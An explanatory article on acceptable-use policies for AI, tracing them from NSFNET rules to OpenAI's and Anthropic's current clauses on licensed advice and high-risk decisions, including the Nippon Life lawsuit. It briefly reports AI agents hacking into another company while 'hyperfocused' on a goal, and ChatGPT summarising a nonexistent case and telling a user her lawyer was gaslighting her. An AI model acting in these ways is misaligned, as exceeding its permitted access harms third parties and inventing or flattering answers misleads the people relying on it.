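# Acceptable-use policies for generative and agentic AI

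## What an acceptable-use policy for AI is

An acceptable-use policy is a binding document that sets out what people may not do with a system and what they may do only under certain conditions. Universities, employers and network operators wrote such policies for computers long before there were any for artificial intelligence. The first rules for an AI model come from its developer, the company that makes it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* governs its Claude models, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) govern ChatGPT and the company's other services. Deployers, the organisations that build products on a model or use one in their work, often add their own rules.

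An acceptable-use policy can prohibit a use or restrict it. A prohibited use stays forbidden whatever safeguards the user adds, while a restricted use is allowed if the user meets stated conditions. Anthropic's policy has both kinds of rule. Nobody may use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to arrest or how long a sentence should be, even if a judge carefully checks every output. A clinic may use Claude to recommend a new dose of a medicine, but only with qualified human review and disclosure. Someone competent in the field, with the power to change the output, must check it before it takes effect, and the patient must be told that AI played a part. Companies can also make exceptions to their own prohibitions. OpenAI grants some partners case-by-case exceptions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with government customers.

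### From computer networks to AI models

Early network policies limited how a publicly subsidised network could be used. In the late 1980s the US National Science Foundation helped pay for NSFNET, the backbone that joined university networks across the country, and let authorised networks use it for free. Traffic was growing by 15 to 20 percent a month or more, according to *Commercialization of the Internet Summary Report* (Kahin, 1990), and commercial services kept asking for access. This could have overloaded the network and created unfair competition with private carriers. The Foundation responded by limiting use by purpose, and from 1988 to mid-1990 a draft policy confined the backbone to "scientific research and other scholarly activities".

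In June 1990 the Foundation reworded the purpose as supporting research and education "in and among academic institutions". In *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, John, a participant on an Internet-history mailing list, recalled that this change was enough to let service providers sign up customers without asking each one for a scholarly purpose. The policy of February 1992, which Partan (1992) posted to another list in *Re: access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, opens with a similar purpose and rules out all other uses. It lists applying for a research grant as an acceptable use and selling tickets to sports events as an unacceptable one. The Foundation also expected the connecting networks to write their own policies, so a researcher could already be under two sets of rules.

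Owners of computers worried instead about misuse by the people they let in. The Internet Activities Board's *Ethics and the Internet* (1989) described access to the Internet as a privilege and listed activities it considered "unethical and unacceptable", starting with attempts to gain unauthorised access. The RFC Editor's *Site Security Handbook* (1991) told administrators that a policy should cover acceptable, unacceptable and restricted uses, and that an unclear one "may leave you unable to prove that a user violated policy". Employers began writing similar policies as their staff went online. IBM (1996) drafted Internet guidelines for its employees with sections on classified data, downloads and email.

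AI developers inherited the form and much of the vocabulary of earlier acceptable-use policies. The change log of OpenAI's policy goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. OpenAI reviewed customers' applications at the time, but in November 2022 it stopped requiring customers to register them and relied on monitoring for violations instead. By April 2024, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) had collected policies from thirty developers.

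The NSFNET policy could forbid any use outside the network's purpose, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such purpose. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examines the November 2025 terms of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. All six listed prohibitions, but none confined the service to a particular scope. As far as the developer is concerned, users may therefore do anything that no clause forbids, so what they may do depends heavily on how each clause is worded.

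### Why the rules bind

A list of forbidden uses has no legal force by itself. According to Klyman, developers usually give it legal force by putting it into the terms of service that users accept or the licence under which people download a model. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, incorporates the Usage Policies by reference, so a business that signs up for the service also agrees to the policy. Several documents can apply at once, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the customer's main agreement wherever the two conflict.

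Keeping the list in a separate document suits the provider because it can revise a policy alone, whereas changing a contract, as TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* points out, requires both sides to agree. OpenAI's change log has fourteen entries in under six years. The contract's terms on responsibility for breaches also favour the provider. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services made users solely responsible for what they typed in and what came out, and reserved the right to suspend or terminate the service. None made clear which violations would lead to which penalty.

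Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that courts often would not enforce these terms. A licence depends on copyright in the thing licensed, and they think that model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and model outputs are largely not copyrightable. Terms of service can also bind only people who deal with the company, so a stranger who picks up an output that a user posted online has not agreed to them. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or an injunction over a breach of such terms, and the only enforcement they could find was the suspension of some accounts.

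The argument is strongest for downloadable models, because a developer has no account to close once the weights are on someone else's machine. It is weaker for hosted services, where the company can cut off a customer without first winning a lawsuit. The threat of losing access may be enough to make a business that depends on the model comply.

An employer's rules have a firmer legal basis because they rest on the employment relationship and don't depend on copyright. Fraser's *Site Security Handbook* (1997), the successor to the 1991 guide, recommended that all personnel sign a statement that they had read the policy and agreed to follow it. It also advised organisations to rely on sanctions where they could not technically prevent a breach.

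### Four layers over one use

Suppose a hospital has bought a chatbot from a software company, and the chatbot runs on Claude. A patient on a blood thinner has had a test, and a nurse at the hospital wants the chatbot to draft a message telling him to halve his dose. In this example, the developer's rules are real, while the law, the software company's terms and the hospital's rules are invented but typical.

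A company's acceptable-use policy cannot waive a legal requirement. If the law lets only a licensed prescriber change a dose, that rule applies whether a nurse got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. Anthropic tells users to follow local law where it conflicts with the company's requirements or adds to them, and OpenAI calls its own rules "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations".

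The next layer is the policy of the model's developer, Anthropic. It defines a "user" as anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including the end users of other companies' products. It therefore covers the nurse, who has no account with Anthropic and may not know whose model is behind the chatbot. The policy lists dose adjustment as a high-risk medical recommendation, so a qualified person must review the message before the patient gets it, and the patient must be told that AI was involved. The reviewer must hold a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity, so the same message might need a different reviewer in another state.

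Anthropic would have required no review if the nurse had only asked how blood thinners work. General information, such as "Leafy vegetables can weaken the effect of warfarin," falls under an exclusion, a passage stating which uses a rule does not cover. Tailored advice applies knowledge to one person's circumstances, as in "Your result is high, so take half a tablet tonight." The distinction is not always this clear, because it can also depend on the question. Once the nurse has typed in the patient's age, test result and current dose, even a textbook-style reply may amount to advice about him.

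The software company has to comply with Anthropic's policy, so it has good reason to include the same requirements in its terms for hospitals. Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers and accountants, appears to pass on Anthropic's requirements in this way, since it hosts an older version of the policy among its pages on third-party restrictions. A deployer can also set stricter rules than the developer. For example, the software company might test the chatbot only on adults' records and forbid its use for children. The nurse would still comply with those terms because the patient is an adult.

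The fourth layer is the hospital's staff rules. The hospital is also a deployer, and it lets only pharmacists use the chatbot for questions about dosage. The nurse therefore may not use it for this message, even though the other three layers would have allowed the message after a prescriber's review.

Any of the four rule-makers can forbid a use, even if the other three allow it. They differ in whom they can act against. The state could act against the nurse's professional licence, and the hospital could discipline the nurse, but the software company would have to act against the hospital. Anthropic can warn, throttle, suspend or terminate, but the account it would most likely act on belongs to the software company, and closing it could take the chatbot away from every other hospital that uses it. Although Anthropic defines "user" broadly, in practice it can reach the nurse only through the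 software company and the hospital.

### The parts of a rule

A slightly more generous version of the hospital's rule might read: "Ward staff may not use the chatbot to recommend a change of medication for a patient unless a licensed prescriber reviews the recommendation first. General information about medicines is exempt. Staff who break this rule lose access." Even this short clause has six parts, and changing any of them matters.

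| Element | In the clause | Changed to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Ward staff | All staff | Pharmacists, who could use the chatbot freely before, now need a prescriber's review |
| Which activity | Recommend a change of medication | Discuss medication | Drafting a summary of a patient's drug history now needs review |
| On whose behalf | For a patient | For any person | A nurse can no longer ask about his or her own prescription without review |
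| Under what condition | A prescriber reviews it first | A prescriber reviews it within a week | The patient may take the new dose before anyone has checked it |
| With what exclusion | General information about medicines | Information about medicines | Staff can pass off tailored advice as information |
| With what consequence | Loss of access | None | The same uses are forbidden, but a nurse in a hurry risks nothing by ignoring the rule |

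Deleting the condition altogether would turn a restricted use into a prohibited one.

Developers make edits of this size to their real policies. In a 2025 update, Anthropic announced that its requirements for high-risk uses applied only when outputs were consumer-facing, and not to dealings between businesses. The current policy, which the tracking site ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, applies them when someone receives advice or is the subject of a decision. An employer that ranks job applicants with an internal tool could have argued in 2025 that the requirements didn't apply because no consumer saw the output, but the current wording plainly covers the ranking.

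Conditions seem harder to write clearly than bans. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) tested the written AI rules of Australian universities against short invented cases, making 300 pairings of university and case. The rules clearly prohibited the use in 40 percent of the pairings and permitted it with conditions in 9 percent. The researchers could not determine an answer from the text in 18.7 percent, and they could classify the remaining 32.3 percent only as potential breaches. Where a rule explicitly prohibited the task, the classifications were unanimous. The study covers only public documents, and staff may well have clearer internal guidance, but a student would have had to rely on much the same texts.

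### Rules for people and training for models

An acceptable-use policy sets rules for the people who use a model. Developers also set rules for how the model itself should respond, which Klyman calls a model behaviour policy. To apply these rules, a developer may remove certain material from the training data, or train the model on human ratings of its answers so that it learns to refuse some requests. It may also run a separate filter over the model's output. The two policies overlap, since one aim of the training is to make breaches of the acceptable-use policy less likely, but their rules can differ. For instance, many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude text.

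An answer from the model therefore doesn't prove that the request was permitted. Henderson and Lemley found that models would not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice even where the developer's terms prohibited using them for professional advice. A refusal doesn't prove much either. Anthropic notes that running into one of its automatic blocks does not by itself indicate a violation. Administrators already knew of this problem in 1991, when the RFC Editor's handbook held users responsible for their actions regardless of the security mechanisms in place. Its checklist for policy writers included the question of whether people may alter files that are not their own merely because the system lets them.

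AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using tools, browsers, accounts or machines, widen the gap between what software can do and what its user is allowed to do with it. If the hospital connected its chatbot to the prescribing system, the software could enter the new dose itself, and a prescriber who checks only outgoing messages would never see it. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including medicine, without human review. A high-stakes action is a decision, transaction, submission or other step that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to services. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with its policy, including when those agents act through tools, browsers and connected systems.

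## OpenAI's rule on licensed advice

OpenAI also restricts tailored advice, but its rule has had at least four wordings since February 2023, with changes to who needs a professional's help and how much help is enough. The latest wording, in force since 20 November 2026, applies to people who build or offer AI tools that advise others, not to people who ask ChatGPT about their own problems.

### From application review to written rules

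At first OpenAI controlled legal and medical products by approving them one at a time. In June 2020 it began letting outside companies build on its models through an API, an interface that connects their software to the model. On 12 March 2021 it added "detailed case-by-case requirements" to its guidelines for these companies, according to its change log. Tingiris (2021) wrote in *Exploring GPT-3* that OpenAI had to approve every application before it went live. Companies could improve their chances by following the guidelines, but they had to submit a product to find out whether OpenAI would allow it.

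Products in law and medicine faced a stricter review. In a 2022 white paper on the European Union's draft AI Act, OpenAI described a list of "high stakes applications" in fields such as law, medicine and finance, whose makers had to identify the risks clearly and manage them. In one example, OpenAI would not support a product that used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support one that suggested text for a job posting, which a person would read before publishing it. Open-ended chatbots may have failed the review. According to an undated and unsigned answer in the forum thread *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, they were too risky, partly because a conversation could turn to medical or legal advice.

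OpenAI gave up this advance check in stages. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), it reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, and that it had sometimes been slow to act where it had no clear policy. It had also ended the API waiting list because it was more confident of detecting misuse. From 25 October 2022, customers still had to submit an application but no longer had to wait for approval, and two weeks later OpenAI dropped registration as well. At the end of November it released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot that anyone could ask for medical or legal advice.

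### How the wording changed

In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules into a single policy with more specific guidance for high-risk industries. The policy prohibited "the unauthorized practice of law" and "offering tailored legal advice without a qualified person reviewing the information". Financial advice needed the same review. The health rule was stricter and barred anyone from using the models to tell people whether they had a condition or how to treat one, even if a doctor checked the answer. Consumer products in all three industries also had to carry a disclaimer about the use of AI and its limits.

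By the end of 2024, OpenAI had put legal, medical and financial advice under one condition. The version that Henderson and Lemley quote allowed tailored advice in these fields after "review by a qualified professional" and with "disclosure of the use of AI assistance and its potential limitations". This clause no longer ruled out a diagnosis that a doctor had reviewed. However, OpenAI's separate service terms state that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, as *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) notes.

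Meta and Google instead prohibited the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession" and left the definition to the law. OpenAI moved closer to this approach in October 2025, when it adopted one policy for all its products. The new policy prohibited "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" and gave law and medicine as examples. It made an exception where a licensed professional had "appropriate involvement".

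This wording was looser than the previous one in some ways and tighter in another. Tailored advice now fell under the clause only if giving it required a licence, so a bot that helped people plan a household budget probably no longer needed a reviewer. "Appropriate involvement" could also mean less than review, since a lawyer who wrote a bot's standard answers in advance has been involved in the advice even without seeing what the bot told a particular client. The clause also no longer required disclosure. But the professional now had to be licensed, not merely qualified, which would exclude an experienced paralegal.

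OpenAI's current policy prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A new sentence says that users may not "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or authorization". A customer could easily have missed both changes, because neither the change log nor the company's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), mentions licensed advice. The change log mentions only clarified requirements for high-stakes uses.

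### The false reports of autumn 2025

OpenAI had posted the 2025 text by 3 October, but the alarming reports came around the time it took effect, on 29 October. Law360's *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* told lawyers that individuals could not use the company's products to provide any such advice. Its opening summary left out the exception for professional involvement. CLEAR's *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing* listed diagnosing a condition and writing legal documents among the tasks the system was not permitted to do. Some lawyers celebrated what they took to be a ban.

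ChatGPT continued to answer legal and medical questions. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health AI team, wrote on X that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice" but would continue to help people understand legal and health information. OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behavior. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), ChatGPT would still draft a contract if asked.

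OpenAI had told its users not to use the service to provide certain advice, but the reports wrongly described this as a rule about what ChatGPT would refuse to do. The restriction also wasn't new, as a version of it had been in the policy since February 2023.

Still, the clause was easy to misread. "Provision of tailored advice" doesn't specify who gives or receives the advice. A tenant who asked ChatGPT about her lease might reasonably have thought that the clause applied to her and that she needed a lawyer, since no other person was giving the advice. OpenAI's denial didn't clear this up, because it described what the model would do, not what users were allowed to ask.

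### Five users under two texts

The 2026 wording settles the tenant's case by stating whom the rule binds and who must receive the advice. The table compares how the 2025 and 2026 wordings apply to five invented users.

| User | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant asks ChatGPT about her own lease | Unclear | Outside the clause |
| A company sells a lease-review bot with no lawyer involved | Prohibited if the advice requires a licence | The same, but explicit about tools |
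| A law firm offers a bot, and its lawyer signs off each answer | Allowed | Allowed |
| A bot calls itself an attorney | No specific rule on credentials | Prohibited |
| A charity's bot gives general information on tenants' rights | Allowed | Allowed |

The tenant is not building or offering a tool, and she is not advising anyone else. Suppose she sends ChatGPT's answer to a neighbour with the same landlord. The 2025 clause could have covered this, because she would be providing the neighbour with advice. The 2026 clause doesn't seem to cover it, although state law might still apply.

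The lease-review company needs a lawyer under either text if its bot tells customers which clauses to challenge. Since the current rule covers "building" as well as "offering", it also applies to a contractor who writes the software but never deals with tenants. The company's best defence is to argue that its product gives no advice that requires a licence. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on the state.

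A lawyer who approves every answer before the client sees it would probably satisfy any version of the rule. It is much less clear whether checking one answer in twenty is enough, because OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". OpenAI also does not say where the lawyer must be licensed. The 2026 clause does not apply if the firm has no bot and the lawyer only uses ChatGPT to draft a letter, because the client gets the advice from the lawyer, who remains subject to professional rules.

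The 2025 policy could have applied to the bot that calls itself an attorney through its general ban on deceit and impersonation, or because no lawyer was involved in the bot's advice. The new sentence prohibits the false credential itself, so a lawyer's approval no longer makes a difference, even if every answer is correct. The firm may presumably still advertise that a licensed attorney reviews the bot's work, as long as one does. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that calls itself a lawyer mid-conversation against the firm's instructions, because the prohibition is on what "you" state or imply.

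California's Assembly Bill 489, in effect since January 2026, prohibits developers and deployers from using terms that falsely suggest a medical licence, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. When Nippon Life sued, New York legislators were already advancing a bill against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, as *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports.

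The charity can publish an explanation of how deposits work without involving a lawyer. It would have a problem if a visitor typed in her own dates and payments and the bot told her to withhold the rent. This is true even if the service is free, because "offering" a tool does not require charging for it. In the forum thread *API usage policy*, a customer with a medical app described a similar distinction. According to the customer, OpenAI's legal team did not object to the app but said that a disclaimer was not enough. The app could give only general information and could not make health recommendations or store personal data.

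### The unauthorised practice of law

Whether legal advice "requires a license" depends on state laws against the unauthorised practice of law, which bar people without a licence from doing legal work for others. People may represent themselves, but in most circumstances an unlicensed friend may not represent them.

These laws were once much less common. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the same right to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a party's unlicensed agent because the licensing law protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". In the late nineteenth century, corporations began doing legal work without lawyers and became a more powerful competitor to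 them. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services to customers in 1917. The laws have therefore protected lawyers' business as well as their clients, which is one reason to be wary of reading them broadly.

The Supreme Court of Ohio (2023) considered charges that a man had held himself out as an attorney and prepared legal documents for two other people. These two charges correspond closely to the two halves of OpenAI's current rule. The court imposed a permanent injunction and a civil penalty on one count, but the bar association had not supported its other allegations with sworn evidence.

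Other cases are hard because nobody has a good definition of practising law. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that states often define it simply as what lawyers do. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition includes preparing legal documents of all kinds and "all advice to clients". Read literally, it could cover much of what a chatbot writes when someone describes a dispute and asks for help.

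Courts have allowed non-lawyers to sell some legal books and software. In 1967 a non-lawyer was convicted of a misdemeanour for publishing a bestseller on estate planning, but the conviction was overturned under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court decided that LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, was not practising law when it helped customers complete forms with information they had supplied. A chatbot can fill in a form in much the same way, but it can also tell the customer which form to use and whether the other side has a case, which looks much more like a lawyer's work.

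### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

Nippon Life, the American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026 (Nippon Life, 2026). The suit arose from a dispute with Graciela Dela Torre, who had received disability benefits under her employer's policy until Nippon Life ended them in 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled for a payment and released the company from all further claims. A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that she couldn't.

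According to the complaint, Dela Torre uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied in February 2025 because "second thoughts are not a valid reason". She then added Nippon Life to another lawsuit and filed 44 motions and other requests in it. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that does not exist. When asked about *Carr* later, ChatGPT summarized it.

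Nippon Life makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with the settlement by inducing Dela Torre to break it.
- It aided her abuse of the court process.
- It practised law in Illinois without a licence.

Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in the state. Such an order could affect far more people than Dela Torre. If the court agreed with the insurer that legal research, analysis and drafting all count as practising law, the tenant in Illinois might have to find help elsewhere.

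OpenAI's 2023 policy already prohibited offering tailored legal advice without review. The complaint wrongly alleges that nothing in the terms prohibited users from using ChatGPT to give legal advice before 29 October 2025, and it treats the delay as evidence of OpenAI's complicity. The earlier rule helps OpenAI against the charge that it had none, but it may also hurt the company, because OpenAI had identified the danger almost two years before Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's letter and its model still answered her.

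Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that by 20 May OpenAI had asked the judge to end the suit, arguing that the complaint should be directed at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. OpenAI's rule on licensed advice gives this argument little support, because the 2023 and 2024 texts were about offering or providing advice, and Dela Torre wanted help with her own case. If she misused ChatGPT, she did so by filing baseless motions, not by asking legal questions.

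OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims of interference and aiding abuse require. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and showed its own intent in how it trained the model. Nippon Life also cites an OpenAI report that described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal when they hacked into another company. That description is awkward for OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT predicts words, but the agents' behaviour is weak evidence of what happened in Dela Torre's chats.

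OpenAI's point about word prediction may matter less to the claim of unlicensed practice, because the passage of the Illinois statute that Nippon Life quotes does not mention intent. However, the insurer based this claim on the older Attorney Act, which was written for unlicensed individuals, and not on the 1917 ban on corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. A ruling against Nippon Life might therefore depend more on this choice of statute than on whether a chatbot can practise law. The case was still pending in October 2026.

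### Liability and access to legal help

Several lawyers read the 2025 clause as an attempt to move liability from OpenAI to its users. Oliver Roberts of the law firm Holtzman Vogel told Bloomberg Law that it was "just a shift in liability" and might not be enough to protect the company. He also thought that if a user sued OpenAI for malpractice, the company could countersue for breach of its terms. Davis pointed out that a malpractice claim needs some kind of agreement to give legal advice, and that OpenAI's wording makes such an agreement harder to show.

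OpenAI had reason to know that a written exclusion could be valuable. Its 2022 white paper discussed a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted providers of general-purpose models from some requirements if their instructions explicitly excluded high-risk uses. OpenAI expected to qualify, but it proposed that providers should also have to assess the possibility of misuse and take reasonable measures against it, rather than be exempted for the wording alone.

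The charge is convincing for people who used ChatGPT for themselves in 2025. The model answered them as before, nobody reviewed its answers, and the policy left them unsure whether they had broken a rule by asking. The charge is much less convincing for companies that sell advice, because they can comply by hiring a lawyer or limiting their product to general information, and either would change what their customers receive. The account of the medical app, if accurate, suggests that OpenAI has sometimes insisted on such changes.

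A strict rule would also harm people who cannot afford a lawyer. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18 percent of filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Roberts expected the 2025 clause to hurt these litigants most, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice despite it. OpenAI makes a related argument in court, describing ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice". The figures show that many people want such help, but not that it improves their chances. Dela Torre lost the motion, and her filings cost the other side about $300,000 if the complaint is right.

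Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to refuse requests that cross from legal information into unauthorised practice, because neither disclaimers nor greater accuracy can separate the two. Such refusals might have stopped Dela Torre's motion, but they would also stop the tenant from learning whether her landlord's deadline is real, and she may have nobody else to ask. A narrower design could explain the lease but refuse to draft a motion in a case that the user says has been settled and dismissed. That seems a better compromise, although a model would often have to rely on the user's own account of the case.

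The 2026 text does not do this. It makes clear that the tenant may ask, which is an improvement, but it does not require anyone to review the answer or give her a remedy if it is wrong. It also treats similar services differently. A company that builds a lease-review bot on OpenAI's model must involve a lawyer and will probably have to charge for it. OpenAI can give the same tenant much the same answer through ChatGPT without a lawyer, because its usage policy binds its customers and not OpenAI.

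## Anthropic's requirements for high-risk advice and decisions

Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses are broader than OpenAI's clause on tailored advice, which covers only advice that requires a licence. They also cover decisions that people make without one, such as turning down a job applicant or evicting a tenant. The policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 lists eleven "High-risk Areas". In all of them, a qualified person must normally review what Claude recommends, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Separate rules apply when Claude controls machinery that could injure someone.

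### Four questions in order

A deployer can apply the requirements by asking four questions:

1. Does the output recommend something on the list for one of the eleven areas? If it doesn't, the high-risk requirements don't apply, though the rest of the policy does.
2. Does an exclusion cover the use? If one does, the deployer owes neither review nor disclosure under these requirements.
3. Is the recommendation wholly favourable to the person, and of a kind for which Anthropic waives review? If so, the deployer may act on it at once where the law permits.
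4. If not, has a qualified person reviewed it? This must happen before the advice reaches anyone who might rely on it, or before anyone carries out the decision.

The waiver for favourable decisions mentions only human review, so Anthropic still seems to require the deployer to tell the person that it used AI. Anthropic makes this slightly less clear by adding that "legal obligations such as disclosure may still apply", which could suggest that only the law requires disclosure in these cases.

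Besides the general information in the hospital example, Anthropic exempts wellness content, such as sleep tips, and help understanding a diagnosis or decision that a qualified person has already given. A chatbot may therefore explain a doctor's letter to a patient without review, but suggesting a different drug would require it. Anthropic also exempts internal drafting, carrying out a decision that a person has already made, and business operations that don't concern a specific individual.

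Another exclusion covers fixed rules and formulas that the model applies without exercising any judgment about the individual. This makes sense for a calculation that a spreadsheet could do, but a company could also ask Claude to write the rule. Suppose Claude suggests that an employer reject everyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. The suggestion isn't about a specific applicant, and applying it takes no judgment, so thousands of people might lose their chance of a job without anyone having reviewed the rule or its application. Employment law or Anthropic's ban on discrimination might still prohibit such a rule, but the high-risk requirements don't seem to cover it.

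### Verbs instead of sectors

Anthropic defines the areas by actions. The table condenses its list and adds an invented use that falls just outside each area.

| Area | Actions on the list | Outside the area |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on their rights or their case; preparing documents for them to sign or file | Explaining what a notice period is |
| Medical | Diagnosing; starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment; interpreting symptoms or test results to do so | Explaining how insulin works |
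| Finance | Recommending specific investments to a person; advising on their taxes | Explaining how index funds work |
| Credit | Approving, denying or pricing a loan; scoring creditworthiness | Sending a reminder that a payment is due |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy; deciding a claim or a request for coverage; cancelling a policy | Forecasting next year's total claims |
| Housing | Approving, denying or ranking applications; starting an eviction | Advertising a vacant flat |
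| Employment | Screening or ranking candidates; setting pay or shifts; evaluating or dismissing workers | Writing a job advert |
| Education and credentials | Admitting students; grading exams that decide graduation; expelling; licensing | Marking practice homework |
| Healthcare access | Setting priority on a waiting list; denying or ending care | Counting the people on the list |
| Public benefits and services | Determining who is eligible and for how much | Explaining how to apply |
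| Legal status and adjudication | Recommending the outcome of a civil case; determining immigration status | Summarising the filings for an arbitrator |

The June 2024 policy listed sectors instead. Anthropic applied it to "integrations", meaning use cases that involved its products, and the healthcare entry covered any that affected "healthcare decisions, medical diagnosis, patient care, or medical guidance". Suppose a hospital uses Claude to decide which rooms its cleaners visit first. Clean rooms affect patient care, so the 2024 entry arguably covered this use. None of the medical verbs in the current list fits, because deciding the order of rooms isn't diagnosing or treating anyone. But if Claude also chooses which cleaners work on Sunday, it is setting shifts, so the employment area applies. The hospital can work this out from the task alone, without deciding whether cleaning is healthcare.

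The sector names also left gaps. In 2024 the education entry covered companies that run admissions tests, language tests or professional exams, and agencies that certify schools. So it did not cover a university that used Claude to decide whether a student had cheated. The current list includes "making a determination of academic misconduct", whoever makes it.

A list of verbs can fail to account for how much is at stake. A café manager who lets Claude write next week's rota is setting shifts, and must meet the same review and disclosure requirements as a clinic that lets Claude diagnose cancer. The manager can easily comply by checking the rota and telling the staff, but probably few cafés will look for a rule about rotas in an AI company's usage policy. Anthropic did add a threshold for exams. Grading counts only if the result determines admission, graduation, a licence or a certificate,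 and multiple-choice tests are exempt. A similar threshold for shifts, such as covering only changes that cut someone's pay, would exempt most cafés.

### Qualified people and meaningful review

Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone who has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. Experience is therefore enough for many of the listed uses. For example, a manager who has hired staff for ten years can review a ranking of applicants without a certificate. This is looser than OpenAI's requirement for a licensed professional.

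The reviewer must "meaningfully" review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. A clerk who can only forward Claude's refusals doesn't meet this requirement, however carefully he reads them, and neither does a doctor who first sees a refusal after the letter has gone out. Anthropic doesn't say how long a review should take, whether the reviewer must open the patient's file or what records to keep. If a doctor with full authority confirms a refusal every five seconds, the only requirement he might violate is to review them "meaningfully".

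Colorado's attorney general adopted more specific rules on automated hiring decisions in November 2026, and the law behind them takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, an employer who wants to show that an AI score did not shape a decision needs evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time they had, and whether they could disagree. Deployers could use the same criteria to test their reviews under Anthropic's policy, because time and access to files are much easier to check than whether a review is meaningful. A reviewer who meets these criteria may still miss errors.

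Anthropic also makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of the result, whereas in 2024 it made "your business" responsible. A junior recruiter who signs off a ranking may now be responsible for it, although her employer chose the tool and decided how many applicants she must review each day. The employer can still lose its access to Claude, but the rule would be fairer if it named both.

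Deployers must clearly disclose their use of AI, but they don't have to name Claude or Anthropic. A line in the small print that a company "may use AI" probably isn't enough, because people can't tell from it whether AI played a part in their own case. Deployers also don't have to give reasons or offer an appeal, so a rejected applicant may learn that AI was involved and still have no way to challenge the result.

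### From 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explains that the company introduced the requirements because some decisions have serious consequences for individuals and call for specialised expertise. A professional in the field had to review advice and decisions given to consumers or the public, as well as decisions about an individual. For uses that involved no direct advice or decisions, Anthropic "strongly encouraged" review but did not require it.

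The September 2025 version still used broad categories. TechBriefly's *Anthropic launches health features for Claude* (2026) quotes its healthcare entry, which by then also mentioned therapy and mental health. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* preserves the clause that required review of "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers". An employer's internal ranking of job applicants fits that wording because it directly affects them even if they never see it, although Anthropic's announcement of this version seemed to exempt such rankings by limiting the requirements to consumer-facing outputs.

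The disclosure requirement has changed more than the review requirement. In 2024 an employer had to inform its "customers or end users", which may not include job applicants. In 2025 it had to inform people only if it presented Claude's outputs directly to them, so it could reject an applicant based on an internal ranking without disclosing its use of AI. The current policy requires it to tell anyone who is the subject of such a decision that AI was involved.

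This makes it hard to accept that little of substance has changed. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports that Anthropic says the duties for high-risk uses remain the same. Those duties are still review and disclosure, but the rejected applicant now has a right to know, which the 2025 clause did not give her. Cornelißen also warns product teams that customers, or their own lawyers, can now hold them to the policy's explicit wording.

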